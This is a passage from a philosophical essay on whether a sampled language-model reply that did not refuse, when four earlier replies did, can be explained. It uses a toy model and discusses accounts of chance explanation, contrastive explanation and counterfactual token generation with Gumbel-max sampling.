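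For the toy model, the forward pass and the softmax formula take the place of quantum mechanics. They give any run from this prompt a probability of 0.25 of ending without a refusal. The fifth reply was a run from this prompt, and the remark in brackets is that it did end without a refusal. Such remarks also let Railton link one chance event to the next. The fifth reply opened with "Okay", went on with "so" and then ended without a refusal, and each step has its own probability and its own remark. In a real model, a refusal rate measured over many samples would not be enough for Railton, because it gives the probability without the mechanism behind it.

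Railton's account, however, covers only events that are truly random. "If something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance," he wrote, and he did not count the results of ordinary gambling devices as chance events. The output of a pseudo-random generator doesn't qualify either, because the seed fixes every number in advance. If the server used one, the fifth reply would have to be explained by deducing it from the prompt, the network, the settings and the seed. Railton's account would apply only if the server took its random numbers from a truly random physical source, such as radioactive decay.

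This restriction seems too severe here. Mellor allows chances even where the details are deterministic. For example, he counts the chance of having a boy as a feature of the parents, even though a child's genes settle its sex at conception. The previous section similarly treated the random numbers as part of the draw. A philosopher who agrees with Railton could still say that the sender's question had an exact answer in the seed.

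### Mellor's defence of high probability

Mellor agreed with Jeffrey and Salmon that an explanation is not an inference, since people who ask for one already know that the thing happened. He still defended Hempel's requirement of high probability, but for a different reason. People want an explanation when something happened but, for all else they know, might not have. A sufficient cause rules out the possibility that it might not have happened, while a probability only reduces that possibility, and reduces it more the higher the probability is.

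Mellor's main objection to Jeffrey and Salmon is that nothing explains an outcome if it would have explained the opposite equally well. Their accounts allow such explanations by design. Smoking helps to explain why someone got lung cancer, but Mellor found it hard to believe that it would explain just as well why someone did not. He was also unmoved by the point that a chance process allows no better explanation, since that does not make the explanation a good one.

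Mellor distinguishes two senses of "explanation". A single factor helps to explain an outcome if it raises the outcome's probability. The whole set of relevant facts explains the outcome only if it makes the outcome probable, and he suggests one half as the natural threshold, since above it the outcome is more likely than not. He applies this distinction to Nancy Cartwright's example of a weedkiller that makes 80% of poison oak plants drop their leaves and doesn't affect the rest. Cartwright observed that the spraying explains why one plant lost its leaves but not why another kept them. Mellor replied that this difference doesn't depend on the 80% figure. A spray that worked on only 40% of plants would still raise the chance of losing leaves and lower the chance of keeping them.

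The missing refusal falls below Mellor's threshold, so the facts before the draw do not explain it. They do explain the four refusals, though not very well, because the probability of a refusal was only 0.75. If an operator's system prompt had raised the probability of a non-refusal from 0.05 to 0.25, the prompt would still help explain the missing refusal, just as smoking helps explain a cancer that most smokers never get.

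The answer also depends on which fact the sender wants to explain. Mellor points out that if ten coin tosses all land tails, it is also true that they did not all land heads. The coin's fairness explains why they did not all land heads, which had a probability of 1,023 in 1,024, but not why they all landed tails. Similarly, the probability that at least one of five replies would lack a refusal was 76%, so on Mellor's account the sender can explain why the batch contained a non-refusal, but not why the fifth reply was one. The threshold looks a little arbitrary, though, because it leaves every roll of a fair die unexplained, however well anyone understands dice.

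### Explaining only the probability

A third possible consequence of Mellor's test is that facts which fit a refusal and a non-refusal equally well explain neither. James Woodward draws this conclusion in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (2025), where he argues that a theory of chance events explains their probabilities. Quantum mechanics explains why a nucleus has a certain chance of decaying, but "it does not explain individual decay events". Woodward extends this to very probable events and to frequencies. Someone who knows that an ice cube was overwhelmingly likely to melt can at best explain that likelihood, not the melting. On this view, the toy model's probabilities would not explain the fifth reply, or why about 250 of a thousand samples lacked a refusal.

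Woodward rejects such explanations outright and says that very few others do, naming the philosophers Philip Kitcher and John Watkins. He argues that an explanation should identify what the outcome depended on, so that we can say how the outcome would have differed if that thing had been different. Probabilities fail this requirement. If the nucleus's probability of decaying had been different, it might still have decayed, so we cannot say that it would not have. Saying only that it might not have decayed is not enough. An atom in Los Angeles might not have decayed if it had not been sunny in Shanghai, but the weather in Shanghai does not explain the decay.

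Woodward can still explain some improbable events. The standard case comes from Michael Scriven. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and most of them never do. Philosophers often put the probability at 0.25. Jones has untreated syphilis and develops paresis, and nearly everyone agrees that the syphilis explains it. Hempel's model rules out this explanation because the probability is too low. Salmon accepts it, and he would say that the syphilis equally explains why Smith, who also had it, did not develop paresis. Woodward accepts the explanation for Jones because Jones would not have had paresis without syphilis, but rejects the one for Smith because Smith would have been free of paresis either way. This reasoning does not use the 0.25 figure, and the explanation would be just as good if nobody knew it.

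The toy model may contain something that works like the syphilis. Suppose that its reply at temperature 0 is a refusal. If the operator had set the temperature to 0, the fifth reply would then have been a refusal, so by Woodward's standard the temperature of 1 helps to explain why it was not. The temperature does not explain the four refusals, which would have happened at temperature 0 as well. This is a real explanation of a single improbable outcome, but probably not the one the sender wanted, because it does not distinguish the fifth reply from the other four. (That is a contrastive question, which needs its own treatment.)

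Woodward and Railton disagree about what the remark in brackets, "(and it did)", adds. Railton admits that without it his account explains only why the event had a certain probability, but he thinks that adding it turns the account into an explanation of the event. Woodward thinks the remark reports the event that needed explaining. Railton seems right that nothing more can be said if the process is random, but that does not show that his account explains why the event occurred.

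Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, take a middle position: the setup explains the outcome, and the chance explains why the setup does so. A full explanation would make the outcome certain, so the explanation of a chance outcome is always partial, and no further fact could complete it. On this view, the prompt, the network and the settings partly explain why the fifth reply lacked a refusal, and the probability of 0.25 is part of the explanation of how they do so. Hicks and Wilson are tempted to say that the setup explains an outcome to the degree that it makes the outcome probable, but they leave the question open. A factor that greatly raises a small probability might explain more than the final probability suggests.

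### Whether higher probabilities explain better

Some philosophers accept that improbable events can be explained but think these explanations are worse than explanations of probable events. Michael Strevens defends this view in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000), using the history of statistical physics. Elliott (2021) names Bradford Skow as another defender in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*.

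In Woodward's reconstruction, Strevens's argument concerns a gas confined to one part of a box. When someone removes the partition, the gas spreads through the whole box. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases from the statistics of their molecules, makes this extremely probable, and physicists took the spreading as evidence for the theory. If a theory explained improbable events as well as it explained probable ones, statistical mechanics would also have explained the gas staying where it was, and that event should have counted in the theory's favour. But the event would clearly have counted against the theory. Strevens concludes that the size of the probability must matter to how well the theory explains.

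Clatterbuck, in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2020), replies that biology is a better place to test this. In the simple textbook model of eye colour, when two brown-eyed parents each carry one gene for brown eyes and one for blue, Mendel's laws give each child a 0.25 probability of blue eyes. Biologists accepted Mendelian genetics because such probabilities were correct, and did not mind that many were low. Clatterbuck concludes that improbable outcomes can be explained as well as probable ones.

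Both sides assume that a theory gains support by explaining the evidence well. Woodward rejects this assumption, since ordinary statistical tests can show which probabilities are correct without settling what explains what. The five replies illustrate why this seems right. Judged only by how probable it makes the fifth reply, a refusal probability of 0.2 would be a better hypothesis than 0.75. But the probability of the whole batch, four refusals followed by a non-refusal, is about 0.079 if the refusal probability is 0.75 and about 0.0013 if it is 0.2, a difference of about 60 times.

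It remains open whether a correct probability explains an outcome better when the probability is high. Woodward objects that if it did, quantum mechanics would explain less about a particle with a 0.5 chance of crossing a barrier than about one with a 0.8 chance, although the same equation gives both figures. The same difficulty arises with a language model, where the same kind of forward pass can give one prompt a refusal probability of 0.99 and another 0.5. It would be strange if someone who could follow every step of both passes understood the replies to the second prompt less well.

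Woodward also explains the child's blue eyes in the Mendelian case without mentioning the probability of 0.25. Her blue eyes show that she inherited the blue-eye gene from both parents, and her eye colour follows with certainty from that inheritance. The sampler's random numbers play a similar role in the fifth reply. The first number explains why the reply began with "Okay", but it doesn't explain the missing refusal, because a refusal was still possible after that word. Only the whole series of numbers determines whether the reply refuses.

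### Explaining an absence

Most of the examples so far are things that happened, such as a decay or a disease. A missing refusal is different, because its probability of 0.25 is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that don't refuse, and most of those replies are extremely improbable. Even if every token had a probability of one half, a particular 20-token reply would have a probability of about one in a million.

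Railton discussed a similar problem with uranium, which can emit a particle at either of two energies when it decays. He thought the sum of the two probabilities explained why a nucleus decayed, while explaining why it decayed at one particular energy required the smaller probability for that energy. He considered it a logical error to use one probability to explain the other fact. By the same reasoning, the probability of 0.25 can be used to explain why the fifth reply did not refuse, but not why the model wrote that particular text.

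How broadly the outcome is described matters most to those who want an explanation to give it a high probability. A missing refusal can be probable even if every possible text is improbable. If the refusal probability were 0.05, Hempel's and Mellor's accounts could allow an explanation of why a reply did not refuse, though not of why it had its exact words. But a broad enough description makes almost anything probable, a danger Woodward raises for numerical outcomes. The fifth reply was very likely to be in English, and explaining that would not help the sender. The description therefore has to come from the question rather than be chosen for its high probability.

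The reason a behaviour is absent also matters. Nothing in a request for a cake recipe calls for a refusal, so a model does not refuse it, just as a person who never had syphilis does not develop paresis. The fifth reply is more like the case of Smith, who had syphilis, which can lead to paresis, but did not develop it. The request was borderline, which is presumably why the model refused it four times, yet it did not refuse the fifth time. On Woodward's view, whatever in the request triggers the refusals cannot also explain the missing one. On Salmon's view it can, which is hard to accept in this case.

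A loosely related question is how different a reply must be before the refusal counts as missing. *The Non-Occurrence of Events* argues that if a cause is simply something without which the effect would not have occurred, the standard for saying that an event did not occur should differ between causes and effects. Two standards seem necessary for the toy model. A refusal, considered as an effect, still occurs if the model writes "I'm unable to help" instead of "I can't help with that". But changing one small word can matter when that word is a cause, since replacing "so" with "but" after "Okay" raises the refusal probability from 0.1 to 0.85.

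### What "no mechanistic answer" would mean

Someone who studied the toy model's internal workings could follow the whole forward pass that came before the first draw. They would find the same calculation in all five runs, ending in 0.7 for "I" and 0.3 for "Okay". They might well report that there is no mechanistic answer to why the fifth reply lacked a refusal. What this amounts to depends on the account of explanation:

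| Account | The missing refusal, as seen from the prompt | What "no mechanistic answer" means |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | No explanation, since 0.25 is too low | Even full knowledge of the network gives no reason to expect this outcome |
| Jeffrey | A chance result of a process that people can understand | The answer to "why" is "by chance", and the mechanism shows how |
| Salmon | As good an explanation as for the refusals | No relevant factor is missing, so the complaint is mistaken |
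| Railton | An explanation, if the draw is truly random | False, because the mechanism and its chance are the answer |
| Mellor | No explanation, since 0.25 is below one half | The mechanism favoured a refusal |
| Woodward | Its probability does not explain it | The mechanism explains why the probability is 0.25, which is a different question |
| Hicks and Wilson | A partial explanation | The mechanism helps, but no answer can be complete |

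The phrase does not mean, on any of these accounts, that the investigator overlooked something in the first forward pass. Examining that calculation more closely would only confirm the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

The verdicts also depend on starting the explanation from the prompt. Once the reply had begun with "Okay so", the probability that it would contain no refusal was 0.9. On Mellor's account, and probably on Hempel's, that opening could explain the missing refusal. But "Okay so" had a probability of only 0.18, and on both accounts nothing before the first draw explains why the reply began that way.

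## Why no refusal rather than a refusal

A sender who asks why the fifth reply did not refuse is usually comparing it with the other four, so the full question is why the model answered rather than refused. Philosophers call a "why this rather than that?" question contrastive, and they call one that names no alternative a plain question. The distinction matters here because some philosophers accept that chance events can be explained but deny that anything explains why a chance process gave one result rather than another.

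### The answer changes with the alternative

Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. The Indian government's failure to store enough food may explain the difference between the countries.

The explanation for a missing refusal also depends on what the reply is compared with. The model refuses requests for bomb-making instructions, and it did not refuse this request because this one is only borderline. If it refuses the same request at temperature 0 but did not at temperature 1, the explanation is that the sampler always takes the most likely token at temperature 0. Neither explanation shows why the fifth reply lacked a refusal when the fourth had one, because both replies answered the same request at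 the same temperature.

Lipton also gives a practical reason for naming an alternative. If a car belches black smoke, a complete list of the causes may not help its owner much, because many of them also keep the engine running. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a full record of the forward passes behind the fifth reply would mostly contain calculations that any fluent reply needs.

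### Lewis on chance events

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, the earlier events that led to it. Every explanation is partial, because nobody can give the whole history, and information about what the history did not include also counts. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when a statesman dropped dead, "just coincidence" is an answer, because it rules out a plot. "By chance" is informative about the fifth reply in the same way, because it rules out a change of model, an altered system prompt and the other hidden causes that could have produced the same result.

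Lewis takes causes and effects to be events, so explaining an absence needs some care. He discusses a man who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. This explains the fact that something protects the man by identifying what protects him. The missing refusal is a similar fact, since it holds as long as the model wrote some text that doesn't refuse. Lewis could explain it by identifying the text the model did write and describing how it came about, including the request, the model's training, the settings, and the draws of "Okay" and "so". That would answer the plain question of why there was no refusal.

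An answer to the contrastive question includes only those parts of the history that would have been missing from the history of the alternative. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other places, so it does not answer the question.

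Lewis argues that nothing can explain why a chance event had one outcome rather than another, because the actual outcome has the same history that the other would have had. Everything before the toy model's first draw would have been the same whether the draw was "I" or "Okay". Lewis adds that this is so "regardless of the respective probabilities". A draw of "I" would be no easier to explain in this sense, although its probability is 0.7.

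The distinction lets Lewis keep two convictions that seem to conflict. People explain chance events all the time, yet it seems essential to chance that one thing happens rather than another for no reason. Lewis holds that we can answer the plain question of why a chance event happened, but not the contrastive question of why it happened rather than another.

Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argues that this does not fully refute the second conviction. Even if a chance event has a substantial explanation, it still happens, in a sense, for no reason if its chance was fixed beforehand. The fifth reply meets this condition because its chance of not refusing was fixed at 0.25 before the first draw. The sender could therefore learn the reply's whole causal history and still say, in Percival's sense, that it lacked a refusal for no reason. In a later paper, summarised on PhilPeople,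 a directory of philosophers, Percival accepts that Lewis found a real dilemma but objects to the structure of his solution. Percival thinks that separating different kinds of contrastive question would partly repair it.

### Where the two histories part

Lewis's argument works well for a single draw, but a reply is a long series of draws. By the time the fifth reply had clearly become an answer, it had a history that most refusals do not share. Of the toy model's refusals, 84% open with "I", 13.6% with "Okay but" and 2.4% with "Okay so".

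Whether the opening answers the contrastive question therefore depends on how the reply would have opened if it had refused. If it would probably have opened with "I", then "Okay so" is part of the causal history of the non-refusal but would not have been part of the history of a refusal. By Lewis's definition, the opening then explains why the reply did not refuse rather than refused. But Lipton points out Lewis's general rule that people who imagine a later event turning out differently normally keep the past as it was. Under that rule, the reply would still have opened with "Okay so" and become a refusal afterwards, so the opening does not explain the contrast.

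Lipton uses this as an objection to Lewis. If Lewis had gone to Oxford, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets. If we instead keep the past fixed until the last moment, it is hard to say why his love of good company would have been a cause of the Oxford trip while the invitation from Monash would not. Lipton also objects that a last-minute change would break the laws of nature, if those laws are deterministic. This second objection does not apply to a sampled reply, because the toy model still refuses one time in ten after "Okay so", but the first one does. A sender who asks "why no refusal rather than a refusal?" has to say where the imagined refusal diverges from the actual run. If it diverges at the first word, the opening is an answer, but the sender will then want to know why the model drew "Okay" rather than "I", which Lewis's account cannot explain.

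### Two replies side by side

Lipton proposes looking for an actual difference between the two cases. Under his difference condition, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the first that has no corresponding event in the history of the second's absence. If one man has paresis and another does not, the first man's syphilis explains the contrast only if the second man did not have syphilis. Lewis's definition wrongly counts the syphilis as an explanation even if both men had it, since one man's syphilis would never have been a cause of the other's paresis. It also counts the Monash invitation as explaining why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford even if both invited him, because that invitation would still not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

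Suppose the fourth reply opened with "I". Then the opening "Okay so" explains why the fifth reply rather than the fourth lacked a refusal. The wording of the request doesn't explain this, because both replies had the same request. Both replies could have lacked a refusal, and Lipton thinks that in such cases we mention the second instance in order to ask about the first. The sender wants to know how the fifth reply's history would have differed if it had refused, with everything it shares with the fourth reply held constant. Only the draws and the text that followed could have differed.

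In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober objects that many contrastive explanations do not involve two histories. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails. Lipton had already conceded a similar difficulty. Warmth explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer whose mercury fell.

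### Hitchcock's relevance condition

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls it an untenable compromise to accept explanations of chance events while rejecting contrastive ones. If the first are possible, he argues, so are the second. He supports this with a condition for when a factor X is relevant to the question "why E rather than A?". As Sober reports it, X is relevant when

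```
P(E | X and B and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | B and (E or A))
```

Here B stands for background assumptions, and "E or A" means that exactly one of the two occurred. Hitchcock includes "E or A" because anyone who asks the question takes it for granted.

The clause makes no difference if E and A are the only possibilities, as with refusal and no refusal. It matters when there are three. Take the copyright request from Larsen's study, treat its shares of refusals, partial answers and full answers as probabilities, and suppose that an added sentence changes them like this:

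| | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| With the added sentence | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The sentence makes a full answer much more likely, but full answers make up 78% of the replies that are either full answers or refusals, with or without it. By Hitchcock's condition, the sentence is therefore irrelevant to why the model gave a full answer rather than a refusal. It is relevant to why the model gave a full answer rather than a partial one, because the share of full answers among full and partial answers rises from 39% to 67% when the sentence is included.

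Sober accepts that the question presupposes "E or A" but denies that the calculation must assume it. The question also presupposes weaker claims, such as that the reply was a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. If the calculation assumes only that, the sentence becomes relevant to the first contrast as well, because the probability of a full answer rises from 0.35 to 0.56. Sober thinks the right assumption depends on the explanation someone is offering and can't be determined from the wording of the question.

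Sober's main objection is that the condition is symmetrical. If X changes the probability of E, given that E or A occurred, it also changes the probability of A. X is then equally relevant to "why E rather than A?" and "why A rather than E?". He thinks an explanation has to identify something that distinguishes the two outcomes, beyond the fact that one occurred and the other did not.

Hitchcock addresses how one history can give different explanations for different outcomes. Elzein (2018), in *The demand for contrastive explanations*, describes his idea using a person who has reasons for and against a choice. The same reasons are present whichever way the person chooses, but different ones cause the choice. Applied to a borderline request, the innocent purpose the sender mentions would be the cause if the model answers, and the risky subject matter would be the cause if it refuses. Elzein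 notes that Lipton's difference condition rules out such explanations, because the reasons for each choice have a counterpart among the reasons for the other.

The move seems weaker for a language model than for a person, at least at the first word. Both features of the request contribute to the same forward pass, which gives "I" a probability of 0.7 and "Okay" a probability of 0.3 on every run. The innocent purpose therefore has the same effect on that calculation in the fifth run as in the fourth.

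### Sober's test

Sober's own criterion has two parts. A true account X explains why E rather than A if

- X describes something that caused E to happen and also caused A not to happen, and
- X gives E a higher probability than A.

By a cause he means, roughly, something that raises the probability of its effect compared with what would have been in its place.

An example shows how the second part works. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red ones, and the ball is green. Salmon thought that the urn's contents explain why the ball was green but not why it was green rather than red, so he denied that all explanation is contrastive. Sober agrees with both of Salmon's judgements but draws a different conclusion. The contents do explain why the ball was green rather than purple, since the urn has no purple balls. An unlikely outcome can therefore have a contrastive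 explanation, as long as the alternative was even less likely.

In the toy model, the purple ball could stand for an opening such as "Sorry", which has no chance of being drawn. The first forward pass gives "Okay" a probability of 0.3 and "Sorry" a probability of 0. This explains why the reply opened with "Okay" rather than "Sorry", but not why it opened with "Okay" rather than "I".

Sober's second requirement sets no minimum probability, whereas Hempel demands a high one. With three possible outcomes at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the first can have a contrastive explanation against either of the others even though its probability is below one half. When there are only two outcomes, the more likely one always has a probability above one half, so for the bare contrast between refusing and not refusing, Sober's requirement amounts to a threshold of one half. Sober also takes this to be Hempel's minimum.

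Untreated syphilis shows that the first part is also needed, because being the more probable outcome is not enough. Syphilis does not explain why one patient developed paresis rather than avoiding it, since most patients avoid it. It also does not explain why another patient avoided paresis rather than developing it, because although avoiding it was more likely, the syphilis did nothing to bring that about.

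### A change of wording

Suppose the sender's first wording of the request had a 0.95 probability of being refused, and the sender then reworded it, which lowered the probability to 0.75. All five replies were to the reworded request. Does the rewording explain why the fifth reply was not a refusal?

If senders use the two versions equally often, the overall probability of a non-refusal is 0.15. With the new wording it is 0.25, so the wording is relevant by Hitchcock's condition. The wording is also relevant to why the other four replies were refusals, because it changes the probability of a refusal from 0.85 to 0.75.

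Sober would deny that the wording explains the missing refusal, since the probability of no refusal (0.25) is below that of a refusal (0.75). He considers a very similar case in which someone tosses a fair coin and gets heads, but would otherwise have tossed a coin biased towards tails. Choosing the fair coin raised the probability of heads, yet its fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. The wording does not explain the four refusals either. They were the likelier outcome, but the new wording made them less likely than the old one did, so it did not cause them.

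Giving the wording no credit may seem harsh, since it raised the probability of a non-refusal from 0.05 to 0.25. Hitchcock and Sober disagree much less if Hitchcock's condition identifies what helps to explain an outcome and Sober's identifies what is enough to explain it. Sober resists this reading because Hitchcock himself equates giving relevant information with giving a contrastive explanation. But a sender deciding which wording to use next time will care about the increase whether or not it counts as an explanation.

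The new wording works better as an explanation of the whole batch. It raised the probability that at least one of five replies lacks a refusal from 23% to 76%, so that result is now more likely than five refusals. By Sober's test, the new wording explains why the batch contained at least one non-refusal rather than none.

### Down the run

The verdict on the fifth reply also changes as the run proceeds. The table applies the second part of Sober's test, the comparison of probabilities, from each prefix in turn:

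| Text so far | Contrast | Probabilities | Is the actual outcome more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | No refusal rather than a refusal | 0.25 against 0.75 | No |
| Prompt only | "Okay" rather than "I" | 0.3 against 0.7 | No |
| Prompt and "Okay" | "so" rather than "but" | 0.6 against 0.4 | Yes |
| Prompt and "Okay" | No refusal rather than a refusal | 0.6 against 0.4 | Yes |
| Prompt and "Okay so" | No refusal rather than a refusal | 0.9 against 0.1 | Yes |

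The opening "Okay so" passes the first part too, because it raised the probability of a non-refusal from 0.25 to 0.9. It therefore explains why the rest of the reply was a non-refusal rather than a refusal. "Okay" alone also explains this, but less well. Sober suggests measuring the strength of a contrastive explanation by subtracting the probability of the alternative from the probability of the actual outcome, which gives 0.2 for "Okay" and 0.8 for "Okay so".

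After "Okay", the network scores "so" higher than "but". If those scores were reversed, "but" would have been the more likely word. Both parts of the test therefore hold if the sender cites the scoring. "Okay" is not by itself the cause that Sober requires, because it made both continuations possible.

There is no comparable explanation of why the reply began with "Okay" rather than "I". The forward pass gave "I" a higher probability than "Okay", but the sampler drew "Okay". The opening explains the missing refusal, and the scoring explains the opening's second word, but these explanations do not combine into one that starts from the prompt. Given only the prompt, a refusal was three times as likely as a non-refusal.

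Moving further down the run always gives a higher probability of a non-refusal, but the numbers eventually stop being informative. Once the text includes half of the requested answer, the probability may be 0.999, but citing that text is close to citing the non-refusal itself. Lewis requires a cause and its effect to be distinct, with neither being part of the other. The opening is part of the reply, so it is safer to say that it explains the later text than that it explains the reply.

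The answer also depends on how broadly the sender describes the alternative. From the prompt, a non-refusal (probability 0.25) is less likely than a refusal but more likely than a refusal that opens "Okay but" (0.102). A real model can phrase a refusal in a great many ways, each of them improbable, so the comparison of probabilities could favour "no refusal" over nearly every particular refusal and still favour refusal in general over "no refusal". Sober makes explanatory power relative to a chosen list of possible outcomes, so his test doesn't determine which list to use. For someone who cares only whether the model refused, the possible outcomes are refusal and no refusal.

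### Replaying the choice

Peter van Inwagen's thought experiment about free will amounts to resampling. He imagined a woman, Alice, who chooses between lying and telling the truth when nothing beforehand determines her choice. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes, God returns the universe a thousand times to its exact state before she chose. She lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and the ratio between the two almost certainly settles to some value. Van Inwagen thought that after watching 726 replays, observers could not escape the impression that the result of the 727th would be mere chance. But if that replay is a matter of chance, so was the original choice, because what God does afterwards cannot affect it. Van Inwagen concluded that such a choice is hard to see as free.

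Peped objects that he moves too quickly from possible outcomes to probable ones. Alice might be able to lie or tell the truth without either having a definite probability. This objection may hold for people, but it does not apply to a language model, because softmax assigns a probability to every token before one is sampled.

Suppose a thousand fresh samples from the prompt include 248 without a refusal. This ratio is good evidence that the refusal probability is about 0.75. It doesn't explain why the 727th sample was among the 248, and it cannot explain the fifth reply, which came before any of these samples existed. By Sober's test, the prompt, the network and the settings do explain the ratio. With a refusal probability of 0.75, there is a 97% chance that the number of non-refusals falls within 30 of 250, and practically no chance that it comes near 500. So the same facts can explain why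 about a quarter of the samples lacked a refusal, rather than half, without explaining why any particular sample did.

A steady ratio is weaker evidence of chance than the thought experiment suggests. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, distinguishes cases in which the ratio settles strictly between 0 and 1, stays constant because every replay goes the same way, or never settles. In a further post, Pruss (2022) denies that convergence supports the hypothesis of a probabilistic structure behind the sequence, although van Inwagen seems to assume it does. If a faulty server blocked the model's refusal on every fourth request, the refusal rate would settle at 0.75, although no outcome would be a matter of chance. The fault would show in the order of the results but not in the ratio. A ratio that never settled would suggest that someone kept changing the model or its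 settings.

McCall and Lowe, in *Indeterminist Free Will*, defend undetermined free choices against van Inwagen by locating the indeterminism more precisely within the process of deciding. In a sampled reply, the indeterminism lies in the draws. Locating it there narrows down what has no contrastive explanation to particular steps, such as drawing "Okay" rather than "I", but those steps still lack one. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that believers in undetermined free choices cannot plausibly distinguish them from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as free. No such argument is needed for a language model, because its choice of words is openly randomised.

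### If the seed settles the outcome

Exact replays of the fifth reply would probably not give a ratio of 0.75. Each replay would restore the pseudo-random generator to its state before the first draw, so all thousand would lack a refusal, barring rounding differences. A server would behave like Alice only if it drew its numbers from a truly random source.

With the seed included, the fifth reply has a contrastive explanation that passes Sober's test as well as any could, because the prompt, network, settings and seed together gave a non-refusal a probability of 1 and a refusal a probability of 0. Sober's main thesis is that a true deterministic theory explains every such contrast within the list of outcomes it applies to, while a true probabilistic theory often cannot. He also describes a drawback of the deterministic theory. If someone draws from the urn 1,000 times, replacing the ball each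 time, and gets 205 green balls, a deterministic explanation may need a separate physical story for each draw. The fact that a fifth of the balls are green is less detailed, but it covers all the draws at once. The same would largely be true of a thousand samples, each with its own seed.

A sender who does not know the seed can still give the outline of such an explanation. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, holds that truly undetermined events have no explanation, but that people can explain a determined event without knowing all of its causes. It is enough that the case had some property that, together with the known facts, guaranteed the outcome. In the fifth reply, the random numbers had this property. The first was at least 0.7, which gave "Okay"; the second gave "so"; and the later ones did not produce a refusal, though one was still possible. The four refusals have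 the same explanation, except that their random numbers lacked the property, so identical facts are not being used to explain opposite outcomes. Until someone can say what the property is, though, the sender learns little more than that something made the difference.

Even the exact seed may not be the explanation the sender wanted. Elzein makes a parallel point against philosophers who say that people are responsible for a choice only if something explains why they made it rather than another. These philosophers want the explanation to lie in the person's character, reasons or motives. But if someone's reasons are closely balanced, the physical state of their brain could determine the choice completely while the reasons still favoured neither side. Determinism guarantees an explanation at some level, but perhaps not at the level these philosophers want. The seed of the fifth reply likewise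 explains why the reply did not refuse rather than refused, but it has nothing to do with the request, what the model learned in training, or anything else that makes the request borderline.

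## What the same run would have produced under a different prompt

Suppose the sender wonders whether the fifth reply would have been a refusal if the request had sounded a little more suspicious. Suppose also that the new wording raises the toy model's probability of "I" from 0.7 to 0.9 but doesn't change the probability of refusal after each first token. The overall probability of refusal then rises from 0.75 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

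This figure describes new replies to the new wording, but the sender is asking about an existing reply, which opened with "Okay" even though "I" was more likely. Researchers disagree about how to represent the random draw, and that choice determines whether the opening is evidence about what the reply would have been under the other wording.

### Intervening and asking a counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) apply to text generation in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Questions of association are about patterns in observed data, such as whether a model refuses suspicious requests more often. An intervention changes something and observes the result, for example by rewording the request and taking a thousand new samples. A counterfactual question is about what would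 have happened on one particular occasion if something had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues complain that research on language models uses these terms loosely, and that many "counterfactual" analyses are really interventions.

Drawing new samples is not enough to answer the sender's question. For example, the sampler might be in one of 1,000 equally likely states when it draws the first token, where 300 of these states give "Okay" under the old wording and 100 do under the new wording. Sampling both wordings many times would reveal those two totals but not how many states belong to both groups, which could be anything from 0 to 100. The fifth reply came from one of the 300, so the chance that it would still have opened with "Okay" under the new wording could be anything from 0 to 1/3.

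The same reasoning works for whole replies. Out of 1,000 states, 250 give no refusal under the old wording and 150 give none under the new one. If we know only these totals and that the fifth reply did not refuse, the probability that it would have refused under the new wording is between 0.4 and 1.

To narrow the range, one has to specify how the sampler turns randomness into a token. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that samplers with the same output probabilities can differ in what the same run would have produced under a different prompt.

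### Replaying the noise

Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues independently proposed the same sampler, the Gumbel-max construction. It uses Gumbel noise, random numbers of which about 95% fall between −1.3 and 3.7. A computer can make one from a random number u between 0 and 1 by calculating −log(−log u). At each step the sampler

1. makes a separate Gumbel number for every token in the vocabulary,
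2. adds each number to that token's logit, and
3. picks the token with the largest total.

This method selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, so nobody could tell from the outputs that the sampler works this way. Because the noise doesn't depend on the prompt, one can change the prompt, compute the new logits and add the noise from the original run.

Under the old wording, the toy model's logits are 0.85 for "I" and 0 for "Okay". If the noise is 0.2 for "I" and 1.5 for "Okay", the totals are 1.05 and 1.5, so the sampler picks "Okay". The new wording raises the logit of "I" to 2.20, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1. With the same noise, the totals are 2.40 and 1.5, so the reply opens with "I". If the noise for "Okay" had been 2.8, the reply would have opened with "Okay" under both wordings.

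In general, "Okay" wins under the old wording if its noise exceeds that of "I" by more than 0.85, and under the new wording if it does so by more than 2.20. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + e^x), which gives

```
P(difference > 0.85) = 0.3
P(difference > 2.20) = 0.1
P("Okay" again, given that "Okay" was drawn) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3
```

Any noise that produces "Okay" under the new wording also produces it under the old one. Shared noise therefore gives the largest overlap that the output frequencies allow.

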